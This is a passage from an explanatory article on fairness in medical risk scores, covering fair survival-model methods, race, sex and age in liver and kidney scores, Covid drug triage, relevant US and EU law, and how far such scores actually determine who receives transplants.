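Censoring hides the order of events in some pairs more often than in others. Suppose that 80% of group A and 50% of group B are still under observation after ten months. If one person in a cross-group pair dies then, the records show the order of events only if both are still under observation, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Wang and colleagues therefore count each pair whose order is known at that point 2.5 times, to make up for the pairs whose order is hidden. They estimate the chance of remaining under observation separately for each group, using the Kaplan–Meier method with departure as the event. They also stop counting at a chosen date, because the weights become very large once few people are left.

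They prove that this estimate approaches the true index as the data grow if, within each group, leaving is unrelated to prognosis and to the risk score. Transplant waiting lists break this condition, because a high score brings a transplant sooner. The method would need changes before anyone could use it to check an organ allocation score.

### Stroke and heart disease

Wang and colleagues tried the index on two real problems. For the first, they combined data from three long-running American studies of heart disease and stroke, and trained three kinds of model to predict stroke within ten years.

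| Model | Both Black | Both white | Black person has the stroke first | White person has the stroke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Random survival forest | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Accelerated failure time model | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The within-group indices differ by at most 0.04, which would normally reassure a developer. The cross-group indices differ by about 0.2. If a clinic used one of these models to ration preventive care, it would often pass over white patients who were about to have a stroke. But Black Americans have more strokes than white Americans, so even a well-calibrated model would probably show a gap in this direction. Calibration results for each group would help to show how much of the gap comes from error, but Wang and colleagues do not report them.

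The second problem concerned PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for predicting cardiovascular disease. PREVENT has separate equations for men and women and leaves out race. Wang and colleagues applied it to about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a large database of American medical records.

| Outcome | Both men | Both women | Man has the event first | Woman has the event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
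| Any cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Disease from clogged arteries | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

The equations are more accurate among women than among men. But in pairs of one man and one woman, they are right more often when the man has the event first, so a shared queue would make more mistakes that disadvantage women. Wang and colleagues consider these cross-group gaps modest.

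### Survival forests with fair splits

Once developers can measure unequal accuracy, they can try to reduce it during training. Zhang and Weiss did this with random survival forests. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 65. At each step, the software normally chooses the question that splits patients into the two groups whose survival differs most. Each tree predicts the same risk for all patients in the same final branch.

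Zhang and Weiss first changed the rule for choosing questions. They took the survival difference between the branches and subtracted the survival differences between demographic groups inside each branch, using logarithms of both. Their later forest uses concordance imparity directly:

splitting score = log(survival difference) − log(concordance imparity)

This amounts to dividing the survival difference by the imparity, so the analyst has no fairness weight to set. But a nearly useless question can score highest if its imparity is close enough to zero. For example, a question with a survival difference of 1 and an imparity of 0.001 scores higher than one with a survival difference of 5 and an imparity of 0.01.

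That drawback is an example of a wider objection, that a developer can achieve equal accuracy by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the programme with 20 places, a developer could make the averaging model equally accurate for both groups by predicting a 22% risk for everyone in A as well. A lottery would then decide every place. On average, B would get ten places instead of none, but only eight of the 20 places would go to high-risk people, whereas all 20 did before.

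Zhang and Weiss compared each group's accuracy in their later forest with and without the fairness term to see which group loses accuracy when the groups are made more equal. Besides SUPPORT and COMPAS, they used data on people released from Maryland prisons (ROSSI) and subscribers to a music service (KKBOX).

| Dataset | Worse-served group | Without fairness term | With it | Better-served group | Without fairness term | With it |
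|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Women | 0.60 | 0.70 | Men | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ROSSI | Black | 0.58 | 0.64 | Other | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS | Black | 0.55 | 0.69 | Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| KKBOX | Women | 0.65 | 0.70 | Men | 0.86 | 0.85 |

On these figures, the worse-served group gained much more than the better-served group lost, and overall accuracy rose slightly, which would largely answer the objection. But the original gaps are so large that they are hard to believe. If Zhang and Weiss followed their own definition, an imparity of 0.20 between two groups of similar size implies a difference of about 0.40 between their separate C-indices, because cross-group pairs count towards both fractions. It would be very unusual for a model to rank hospitalised men that much better than hospitalised women.

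Hu and Chen later measured the imparity of an ordinary Cox model on SUPPORT, also between women and men, and got 1.4 percentage points, where Zhang and Weiss had reported 17.5. The two teams' Cox models also had very different C-indices, 0.60 and 0.74, so their data or variables probably differed, but that seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference in imparity. Until someone reproduces Zhang and Weiss's results, they are weak evidence that fair forests help disadvantaged groups with so little loss of accuracy.

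### Checking calibration as well

A model can rank patients equally well in every group and still predict the wrong risks, so Zhang and Weiss added a second test, called fair calibration. The test sorts each group's predictions into ten bands and compares the average predicted risk in each band with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the actual risk. A model passes if the mismatch is not statistically significant in any group. Their forests passed on every dataset, while the ordinary Cox model, the ordinary forest and the neural network DeepSurv failed on all of them.

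Passing the test is weak evidence when a group is small, because the test is then unlikely to detect a mismatch. ROSSI has only 432 people, before any division into groups and bands. A model can also pass the 2022 version of the test if its errors are similar in every group. That is reasonable for a single queue, but not for a rule of treating everyone above a set risk.

### Training for the worst-served patients

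The forests require a list of the groups to protect. Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, point out that the people a model serves worst may belong to a combination of groups that nobody thought to list, such as older women of a particular race. Making the list also requires someone to decide where to divide ages into bands. Their method needs no list during training. It uses each patient's loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction for that patient gets worse. The analyst chooses a minimum share of the population, α, and the method is designed to keep the average loss low in every subgroup at least that large.

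Nobody can check every possible subgroup, so the method minimises an upper limit on the average loss of the worst one. Its objective, in the dual form that a computer can solve, is

C_α · √(average of [Lᵢ(θ) − η]₊²) + η, where C_α = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Lᵢ is patient i's loss, θ is the set of model weights, and η is a threshold. The symbol [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero, so patients with losses below η contribute nothing to that term. Training alternates between finding the best η for the current model and adjusting θ to reduce the objective.

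Suppose nine patients each have a loss of 1, a tenth patient has a loss of 5, and α is 0.5. The best η is then about 0.55 and the objective is 3.1, which equals a weighted average of the losses in which the tenth patient has 52% of the weight instead of the usual 10%. The average loss in the worst half of the patients is only 1.8, so the upper limit of 3.1 is pessimistic. If α were 0.1, the tenth patient would get all the weight.

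A patient may have a high loss because the model fits similar patients poorly, but a healthy patient who dies of something nobody could have foreseen also has a high loss. The method cannot distinguish between these cases, so much of the training may go toward fitting deaths that no model could predict.

### Why the Cox model needs special treatment

The theory behind this method assumes that each patient's loss depends on that patient alone, but in a Cox model it also depends on other patients' scores. Cleo's chance of being the one to die was 0.8/2.0, and the 2.0 includes Dan's score. Her loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. Lowering Dan's score would reduce her loss even if her own score stayed the same.

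Hu and Chen tried three ways round this. The simplest is to use the Cox losses anyway, without any guarantee from the theory.

The next approach is to split the patients at random into two halves and compare each patient in the first half only with people in the second, whose records stay fixed. If Ada and Cleo are in the first half and Ben and Dan in the second, Ada's chance becomes 3.0/(3.0 + 1.5 + 1.2), or 53%, instead of 46%, and her loss no longer depends on Cleo. The halves then swap roles, so training uses every patient. Hu and Chen (2024) prove that under certain conditions the loss from this procedure approaches a stable value as the number of patients grows.

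The third way is exact, and estimates the baseline hazard during training instead of afterwards, adding one parameter for each date on which someone died. Each patient's loss then depends only on that patient's own record and the shared baseline, not on other patients' scores. Without the fairness objective, this version would produce the same weights as an ordinary Cox model.

The exact version also improves fairness by giving censored patients a loss of their own. In the ordinary Cox loss, a censored patient such as Ben has a loss of zero however bad the prediction is, so the first two approaches never give such patients extra weight. If members of one group often lose their insurance and leave the records, few of them can count as badly served under those approaches.

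### Smaller gaps and worse rankings

Hu and Chen tested the method on the FLC and SUPPORT datasets and on 28,018 breast-cancer patients from SEER. They chose the settings that gave the lowest imparity on held-out data while letting the C-index fall by at most 5%, the same limit Keya and colleagues used. Choosing the settings required group labels, although training did not, and Hu and Chen say it is an open question how to choose α without these labels. The table shows their results for Cox models, with imparity in percentage points.

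| Dataset (groups) | Measure | Ordinary | Cox losses used anyway | Split | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC (age) | C-index | 0.8032 | 0.7959 | 0.7964 | 0.7821 |
| | Imparity | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| SUPPORT (gender) | C-index | 0.6025 | 0.5734 | 0.5701 | 0.5884 |
| | Imparity | 1.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| SEER (race) | C-index | 0.7025 | 0.6927 | 0.6872 | 0.6833 |
| | Imparity | 2.52 | 2.31 | 2.83 | 1.30 |

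No version was the fairest on every dataset. The exact version was the fairest on SEER but nearly doubled the gap on FLC. Hu and Chen write that the simplest version consistently has lower imparity than rival methods. That holds for the Cox models on FLC and SUPPORT, but on SEER the individual penalty of Keya and colleagues had lower imparity, at 1.98 points.

In the SUPPORT results, closing the small gap between women and men left both with a less accurate ranking than the worse-ranked group had before, which is a clear case of levelling down. The overall C-index always lies between the two groups' concordance fractions. In the ordinary model, the fractions were 1.43 points apart and the overall value was 0.6025, so the worse-ranked group had at least 0.588. With the simplest version, the better-ranked group had at most 0.578. For FLC, where the gap was also small, the same calculation gives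 at least 0.798 for the worse-ranked group before and at most 0.796 for the better-ranked group after.

Other kinds of survival model did better. DeepHit is a neural network that predicts the probability of the event in each interval of time. On SEER, the method reduced DeepHit's gap between age groups from 1.4 points to 0.8, and the model still ranked patients well, with its C-index falling only from 0.716 to 0.711. But its Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.28, which is worse than giving everyone a 50% chance, so its predicted probabilities were no longer useful. Hu and Chen did not measure calibration directly but suggest doing so in future work.

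Wang and colleagues suggest training models on the group-conditional C-index itself. They warn that minimising the differences between indices could encourage levelling down, which means making predictions worse for the better-served group. They propose raising the lowest index instead, which levelling down does not achieve. However, this method might pass up a large overall improvement to avoid a small loss in the lowest index.

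Raising the lowest index can still worsen calibration. In the example where 40 patients die in group 1 and 20 in group 2, the lowest index is 0.60. Adding ten points to every score in group 2 would raise the lowest index to 0.75, so this rule would select the model with incorrect risks over the one with correct risks.

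## Whether a score should include race, sex or age

Most of the methods for building fairer models use patients' groups to train or check a model. Whether the score itself should use a patient's race, sex or age is a separate question.

The argument for including race, sex or age is that it makes a score more accurate. Suppose a blood-test result goes with a 30% risk of death in women and a 20% risk in men. If equal numbers of women and men have that result, a score that ignores sex will give them all a risk of 25%. A man with a slightly worse result will then go ahead of a woman who is in more danger, so leaving sex out harms women even though it looks like equal treatment.

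Opponents reply that a group term applies an average to people who may be very different from it. Race in particular is a poor guide to a person's biology, and differences between racial groups often come from poverty or worse medical care. A race term can make these differences look biological. In a plan that first treats the patients most likely to survive, it can also give patients lower priority because of what happened to other people of their race.

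American health systems have reached different answers. They added sex to the score that ranks patients for liver transplants, removed race from the equations that estimate kidney function, and briefly counted race when rationing Covid drugs.

### Sex in the liver score

MELD, the American urgency score for livers, uses creatinine to detect failing kidneys. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's creatinine can look healthier than a man's when her kidneys are working just as badly. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* says this is why older versions of MELD often understated women's risk of death. According to *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, women had no such disadvantage before the United States adopted MELD.

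Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*, set out to fix this with the records of patients who joined the American liver list from 2016 to 2018. They fitted Cox models to predict survival for 90 days after joining. The Hospitalist reports that they used 20,587 patients to build the score and 8,823 to test it. The University of Washington's *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) 3.0 for ages 12 and older* gives the resulting formula:

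MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 · ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 · (137 − sodium) − 0.24 · (137 − sodium) · ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 · ln(INR) + 11.14 · ln(creatinine) + 1.85 · (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 · (3.5 − albumin) · ln(creatinine) + 6

Low sodium and low albumin, a protein made by the liver, are signs of advanced disease. Because of the two products in the formula, low sodium adds fewer points when bilirubin is high, and creatinine adds fewer when albumin is low. Bilirubin, INR and creatinine results below 1 still count as 1. Creatinine now stops adding points at 3 instead of 4. Changes in sodium affect the score only between 125 and 137, and changes in albumin only between 1.5 and 3.5.

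In the calculator's survival formula, 1.33 points correspond to a hazard about 27% higher, which is the model's estimate of the added risk for women with the same blood test results as men.

The sex term corrects for the average woman, so it can be wrong for an individual. A man with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5, a creatinine of 1.5 and normal sodium and albumin scores 19. A woman with equally damaged kidneys might have a creatinine of only 1.2. If her other results matched his, she would score 17 without the sex term and 18 with it, so the term would close about half of the gap. But if she were unusually muscular and had the same creatinine as the man, she would score 21 and go ahead of him.

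OPTN's rules treat the sex term partly as a stand-in for body type. Hospitals decide which sex to enter for the calculation, and may consider whether a transgender patient is on hormone therapy. Adolescents of both sexes get the 1.33 points, because OPTN found no gap between girls and boys.

In testing, the new score ranked patients only slightly better overall than the version it replaced, with a C-index of 0.869 instead of 0.862. But it moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died into a higher priority band, and women gained most. In a simulation of the waiting list, it reduced deaths by less than 1%, from 7,850 to 7,788. These results are for the whole formula, so they don't show how much the sex term contributed.

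### What happened to women after the change

The United States began using MELD 3.0 in July 2023. *MELD 3.0* (UPMC, 2025) and *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) both compare patients who joined the waiting list before and after that date.

| | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
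| Survival at 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Survival at 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |

UPMC concludes that the score is working and Di Napoli and colleagues call it a failure, but their figures differ less than their conclusions. In both studies, women still did worse than men after the change, though the survival gap shrank by nearly half. The margins of error in Di Napoli and colleagues' study are wide enough that the narrowing there could be due to chance. They also report that women's hazard was 16% higher than men's, but this is an average over both periods, so it can't show whether the gap changed.

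Official figures show more progress on transplants than on deaths. Plasencia (2025) found in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* that the share of women leaving the list because they had received a liver from a deceased donor rose from 59.5% to 65.8%. For men it rose from 65.1% to 67.7%. The overall rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant did not change significantly. Kwong, Lake and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that in 2024 there were 109 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting among women and 112 among men. But women still died at a higher rate while waiting, 15.0 per 100 patient-years compared with 12.4 for men.

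The gap may persist partly because creatinine was only part of the problem. Small patients often can't take a liver from a large donor, however high their score. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates and found that women had 14% lower odds of a transplant than men before the new score was introduced. Adjusting for height removed the difference. Women's odds improved relative to men's at first, but the gain faded, and the researchers estimated from their model that by September 2024 women were further behind men than before the change. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal transplant rates in the official figures for 2024, so it needs confirming.

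If height matters this much, a score that adds points for being female gives them to tall women who may not need them and leaves out short men who might. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women would reduce deaths. Kim and colleagues considered height but chose sex because its effect was larger and more consistent.

### Age

Di Napoli and colleagues want the liver score to include age as well, and they call it unethical to leave out such a strong predictor. In their data, patients aged 65 or over had 3.5 times the hazard of death of those aged 18 to 35 over 180 days, after adjustment for MELD, sex and race. Among patients with MELD scores above 34, about 65% of the older group and 87.5% of the younger group survived 180 days.

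The argument from accuracy is the same for age as for sex, and the numbers are larger. But age also raises the fair-innings objection that older patients have a weaker claim to a scarce organ. Adding age to an urgency score would move older patients forward, while adding it to a prediction of survival after treatment would usually move them back. Britain's liver score uses age in both predictions, and the net effect favours older patients.

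### Race in kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse function. For years, the standard equations also included race. HCPLive (2026) explains that the two main ones multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159 or 1.210.

The multiplier had a statistical basis, because Black patients have higher creatinine on average for the same kidney function. Researchers attributed this to muscle mass, as they did the difference between men and women, but had little direct evidence for that explanation.

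The multiplier mattered for transplants because American adults start to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 18 without the multiplier. The multiplier raises it to 20.9, so waiting time does not start. Unless the patient begins dialysis first, it starts only when the figure without the multiplier falls to 17.3. If that figure falls by two points a year, the patient loses about 16 months of waiting time while it drops from 20 to 17.3.

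Removing race did not make the estimates equally accurate for everyone. In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues compared the equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 points. A new equation without race underestimated it by 3.6 and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. This is the best evidence for the warning that dropping a group variable creates new errors. An underestimate helps a patient join a transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce the dose.

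Inker and colleagues also found that adding cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle, made the equation without race more accurate and reduced the difference between groups. The new equations still use age and sex, so they do not settle the general question of whether to count group membership.

### Giving back lost waiting time

According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, the transplant network banned equations with a race term in July 2022. From January 2023, it let hospitals backdate a Black candidate's waiting time if old records showed an eGFR that was above 20 only because of the race term. Undoing the effect of the race term meant using race again, since only Black candidates could have lost time this way.

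A study published in March 2026 found that 21,119 candidates received a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years, HCPLive reports. An earlier analysis of the first year found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected, according to CU Anschutz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. This would be expected from a single correction, which moves people forward once and does not add kidneys.

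The network's two-year review, OPTN (2024), found that the share of kidney transplants going to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points. Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 points. Deaths on the list fell for every group, including Black candidates, so the correction probably does not explain that decline.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction at one hospital. Only 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove what they had lost, and nine had already died. Patients who first saw a doctor when their kidneys had failed are the least likely to have old test results, so the correction does the least for people who had the worst earlier care.

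The score for donated kidneys, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, also used race. It treated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one, which gave hospitals a reason to turn it down. The network removed race from the index in October 2024. Kidneys from Black donors did fail more often on average, but much of the difference seems to come from variants of a gene called APOL1. Only about 13% of Black Americans carry two copies of the risky variants, so the race term marked down many good kidneys. Without it, recipients no longer get a warning from the index about kidneys from donors who do carry two copies. A genetic test could provide that warning without penalising every Black donor's kidney.

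### Race and scarce Covid drugs

When new Covid drugs were scarce in the winter of 2021–22, some states counted race directly. New York told doctors to treat being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor for severe illness, citing long-standing social and health inequalities. Minnesota and Utah gave such patients two extra points in their priority scores, one more than Utah gave for heart failure.

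David Kent, Keren Ladin and Kenrik Duru discussed these policies in a 2022 article, *Equal treatment for equal risk*. On the principle in its title, if Black patients are in more danger than white patients of the same age with the same illnesses, a score that ignores race will underestimate their need. Race may also carry information about undiagnosed illnesses, which a checklist of medical conditions would miss.

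But the drugs were for people who already had Covid, so the relevant risk was of dying once infected. A 2021 review by Katherine Mackey and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic Americans were much more likely than white Americans to catch Covid and to die of it, but that the death rate among those infected was similar. This weakens the case for two points, although it does not rule out a higher risk for some groups or in some places. These figures better support giving vaccines by race, because vaccines go to people who have not yet caught the disease.

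The policies did not last long. Minnesota and Utah dropped race from theirs in January 2022 amid criticism and threats of legal action. White residents sued New York, but federal courts dismissed the cases because the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them. The courts therefore never decided whether the policy was lawful.

Kent and Ladin's research group at Tufts Medical Center argues that fairness means different things in different medical decisions, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *A Rubric for Algorithmic Fairness for Predictive Analytics in Healthcare*. When a doctor and a patient choose a treatment together, a more accurate prediction can help that patient without disadvantaging anyone else. In rationing, giving one patient points moves another down the queue. Someone could therefore accept race in a calculator that helps patients decide about surgery and still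 reject it in a score used to ration drugs.

### Splitting a survival gap into paths

Much of this dispute is about why groups differ. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, by the statistician Drago Plečko, splits a survival gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. It sorts the data into group membership, background (such as age, sex and the wealth of the patient's neighbourhood) and illness (such as diagnosis and severity). The method estimates a survival curve for every combination of these, then calculates what average survival would be if one group's patients took on the other group's circumstances, one step at a time.

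The table shows the steps with invented figures for Indigenous and other Australians in intensive care.

| Survival given background and illness | Illness given background | Background | Share alive after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | Indigenous | Indigenous | 90% |
| Other | Indigenous | Indigenous | 89% |
| Other | Other | Indigenous | 92% |
| Other | Other | Other | 90% |

The first step lowers survival by one point. This is the direct effect, the part that recorded background and illness do not explain. The second step, the indirect effect, raises survival by three points because other Australians of the same background arrive less ill. The last step, the spurious effect, lowers survival by two points because other Australians are older. The three effects add up to zero, so a simple comparison would show no gap.

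Plečko found much the same pattern in the real records of 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, who were admitted to 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Indigenous patients fell increasingly behind in survival over the first three weeks. The gap then narrowed, and after day 80 it was no longer statistically significant. But worse illness on arrival still lowered their survival by almost three percentage points by day 50, and by more later. This is a large effect when fewer than 10% of all patients died. Indigenous patients' lower average age and a direct effect in their favour offset it.

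He also looked at how soon patients returned to intensive care. Patients who die can't return, so he had to assume how closely the risks of death and return are linked, and he tried three values for that link. Indigenous patients seemed to return more often, mainly because they had been more ill, but these estimates are much less certain.

Of the three paths, opponents of group terms object most to including the direct effect in a score, because that means ranking two patients differently when they differ only in race. Supporters would include it if it reflects a real difference in risk. MELD's sex term represents a direct effect, because it gives women and men with identical blood tests different scores.

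Whether people object to the indirect effect depends on who gets priority. Few would object to a queue that moves Indigenous patients forward because they are more ill. But a triage plan that favours likely survivors moves them back for the same reason, which Riviello and colleagues consider unjust. Others would reply that a ventilator should go to the patient it is most likely to save, whatever made the others ill.

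The third path is "spurious" only in a technical sense, and it may still be harmful. It includes both age differences between racial groups and neighbourhood poverty. Most people would not call the age differences a racial injustice, but many would count the effects of neighbourhood poverty as part of one.

The results also depend on having measured every relevant factor. Plečko notes that living far from a hospital could affect both how ill patients are on arrival and how they do afterwards, and the analysis does not account for it. The direct effect is whatever the other variables don't explain, so it can't be attributed to biology or to discrimination by doctors. It might come from the severity score he used to measure illness. If that score overstates Indigenous patients' risk, they will seem to survive better than expected.

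### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. The rule does not ban scores that use race, sex or age. According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals and other providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

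Providers have had to comply since May 2025. That October, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the provision on decision tools in its list of cancelled provisions. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce that provision. The American College of Radiology points out that the health department has reorganised and removed several of its online guides to compliance.

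The duty to search for risky tools covers only those that use a protected characteristic. It would not have covered the hospital software that predicted costs, which did not use race, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. A rule has a "disparate impact" if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how the health department stopped using disparate impact that year to identify discrimination under Title VI, the main federal ban on racial discrimination by organisations that receive public money. Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may make it harder to challenge a biased score that does not use race. A score that openly uses race can still be challenged as intentional discrimination.

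The European Union's AI Act instead regulates systems by how people use them. It classes AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. Developers of such systems must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It is uncertain whether a fixed formula such as MELD counts as AI under the Act.

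The Act has no rule on whether a triage score may include race, sex or age. Discrimination laws mostly govern that question. But the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process data on race, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. A developer can therefore test a score on different racial groups even if the score leaves race out.

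## Whether a fairer model changes who gets care

Removing bias from a score helps patients only to the extent that the score decides who gets care. Patients need a diagnosis, a referral and a place on the list before a score can rank them. Even then, hospitals turn down many organ offers, and some organs go to people outside the ranking.

### How much the British liver score decides

In Britain's liver scheme, a computer ranks most adults on one national list by predicted benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, only 35% of the 28,659 offers in the scheme's first 90 months went to named patients, so the score may have less influence than the national ranking would imply.

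Hospitals may receive many offers of the same liver, so counting the livers that reached a patient is more useful than counting offers. This table combines several of the review's figures and leaves out some livers from the first wave of the pandemic, when the scheme stopped naming patients for about three months.

| How the liver reached its recipient | Livers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named patient, ranked by the benefit score | 2,389 | 38% |
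| Donor's heart had stopped, so the hospital chose the patient | 1,687 | 27% |
| Fast track, after hospitals had declined it at every earlier stage | 777 | 12% |
| Emergency patient | 725 | 12% |
| Named patient with a variant syndrome, ranked by waiting time | 209 | 3% |
| Children, multi-organ transplants and other special cases | 507 | 8% |

The score therefore determined who received fewer than four livers in ten. That share is also shrinking, because surgeons are using more livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These made up 21% of transplanted livers in the year before the scheme began, 38% in 2024–25 and 43% in the following six months.

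### Declined offers

Reaching the top of the list often doesn't lead to a transplant. British hospitals declined 54% of the offers to named patients. They accepted another 20% but did not use the liver for that patient, so only about a quarter of named offers ended in a transplant. Many of the declined livers were usable, since someone else later received the liver in 3,182 of the 5,325 refusals. The typical patient had two named offers, but 69 patients had 11 or more, and one had 34.

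Hospitals can have good reasons to decline a donated liver, such as the liver being too large or the patient having an infection. But some hospitals are more cautious than others. Suppose one hospital accepts 60% of offers and another accepts 30%. After two offers, a patient at the first has an 84% chance of a transplant and a patient at the second has a 51% chance. If one group of patients mostly attends the second hospital, that group will get fewer transplants even under a perfectly fair score.

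*Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) quotes Syed Ali Husain, a doctor who studies differences between American hospitals, on a 16-fold variation in how quickly their kidney patients get a transplant. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys. The woman in the title had expected to wait about six months. After learning that hospitals differ in which organs they refuse, she moved to one across the country and had her transplant within weeks.

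Location also matters for patients with the same urgency score. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* looked at candidates with MELD scores of 37 or more, who are close to death. Those at hospitals in areas with few people had 1.7 times the odds of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant as those in moderately populated areas.

### Exceptions and organs that skip the queue

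For some patients, a fixed rule sets the score, rather than the MELD formula. American patients with liver cancer can receive exception points after six months if their tumours are within set limits. *Shrinking Giants* explains that they then get a score three points below the median MELD at which patients in their area receive transplants. If that median is 28, they get 25, whatever their blood tests show. A fairer MELD formula would not change how these patients rank against each other.

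Such exceptions can be too generous. In Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, 22.6% of liver-cancer patients with exceptions died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 34.3% of patients without exceptions. American heart patients often rely on exceptions too.

In the United States, many organs are now allocated without following the ranked list. The organisations that collect donor organs may depart from the list in exceptional cases, for example when an organ would otherwise go to waste. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports that such departures rose from about 1% of allocations in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. The figure for June 2025 was 15.2%, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, from Becker's Hospital Review.

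*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* attributes the trend in kidneys partly to regulators, who now hold these organisations accountable for how many of the organs they collect reach a patient. Working through refusals takes time, and about one in five donated organs goes unused, so skipping the list may save some organs, but it also favours certain hospitals. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access*, from ConsultantLive, describes a study of 3,644 liver donors from 2022 to 2024. Eleven hospitals received more than half of the diverted livers, although seven of them were also among the hospitals most often passed over. The share of livers diverted ranged from 3.5% to 40.2% across the organisations that collected them.

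### Patients who never join the list

The largest gaps in access may arise before any patients are ranked. Russell Rosenblatt, a liver specialist, examined how many of 104,167 Americans who joined a liver waiting list between 2014 and 2024 had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. *Insurance, Region, and Ethnicity Drive Gaps in Liver Transplant Access* (McNulty, 2026) reports the results.

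| Hospital's liver transplants per year | Medicaid share of listings, states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 | Medicaid share, states that never did |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 to 100 | 21% | 13% |
| Over 100 | 24% | 10% |

States that never expanded Medicaid have fewer people on it, so a lower share of listings there is partly expected. But that can't explain differences between hospitals in the same state. Medicaid patients made up 0.2% of listings at each of the two largest centres in Texas and 18.2% at another Texas hospital. According to an abstract of the study, which McNulty (2026) covers in *Health Care Disparities Persist Across Liver Diseases*, the two large centres had about 2,800 listings between them, so they listed only about six Medicaid patients in a decade. Rosenblatt thinks hospitals fear losing money on these patients. But he couldn't see who had been referred,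 so he can't say how many the hospitals turned away.

Access to liver transplants also varies by region. Sharmitha Yerneni and colleagues compared the number of people listed for a transplant because of alcohol-related liver disease with the number who died of it. There were 31 listings for every 100 deaths in the Northeast and 12 in the West. Maryland had 63 and Alaska had 4. Poorer states tended to have lower ratios. The ratio is a rough measure of access, because not everyone who died would have been suitable for a transplant.

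Some patients are at a disadvantage even earlier. People with cirrhosis need regular scans, because doctors can offer a transplant for liver cancer only if they find it before it grows too large. In a study of 1,326 patients, only 26% had a scan every six months. The odds of being scanned that often were 45% lower for people on Medicaid and 36% lower for Spanish speakers, after adjusting for other factors. Hispanic Americans are also less likely to have private insurance, and doctors are less likely to refer publicly insured patients for a transplant. The disadvantage can continue after patients join the waiting list. In a 2024 study of patients with fatty liver disease, reported by HCPLive, Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to leave the list without a transplant.

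A fair score cannot make up for these gaps. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B need a liver. Hospitals put 60 from A and 30 from B on the waiting list, all equally ill, and 45 livers become available. A fair score gives everyone on the list the same chance, so A gets 30 livers and B gets 15. The score would pass every test of fairness that uses waiting-list data. To split the livers evenly, it would have to give listed patients in B twice the chance of those in A, although they are no sicker.

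### Software that learns to allocate

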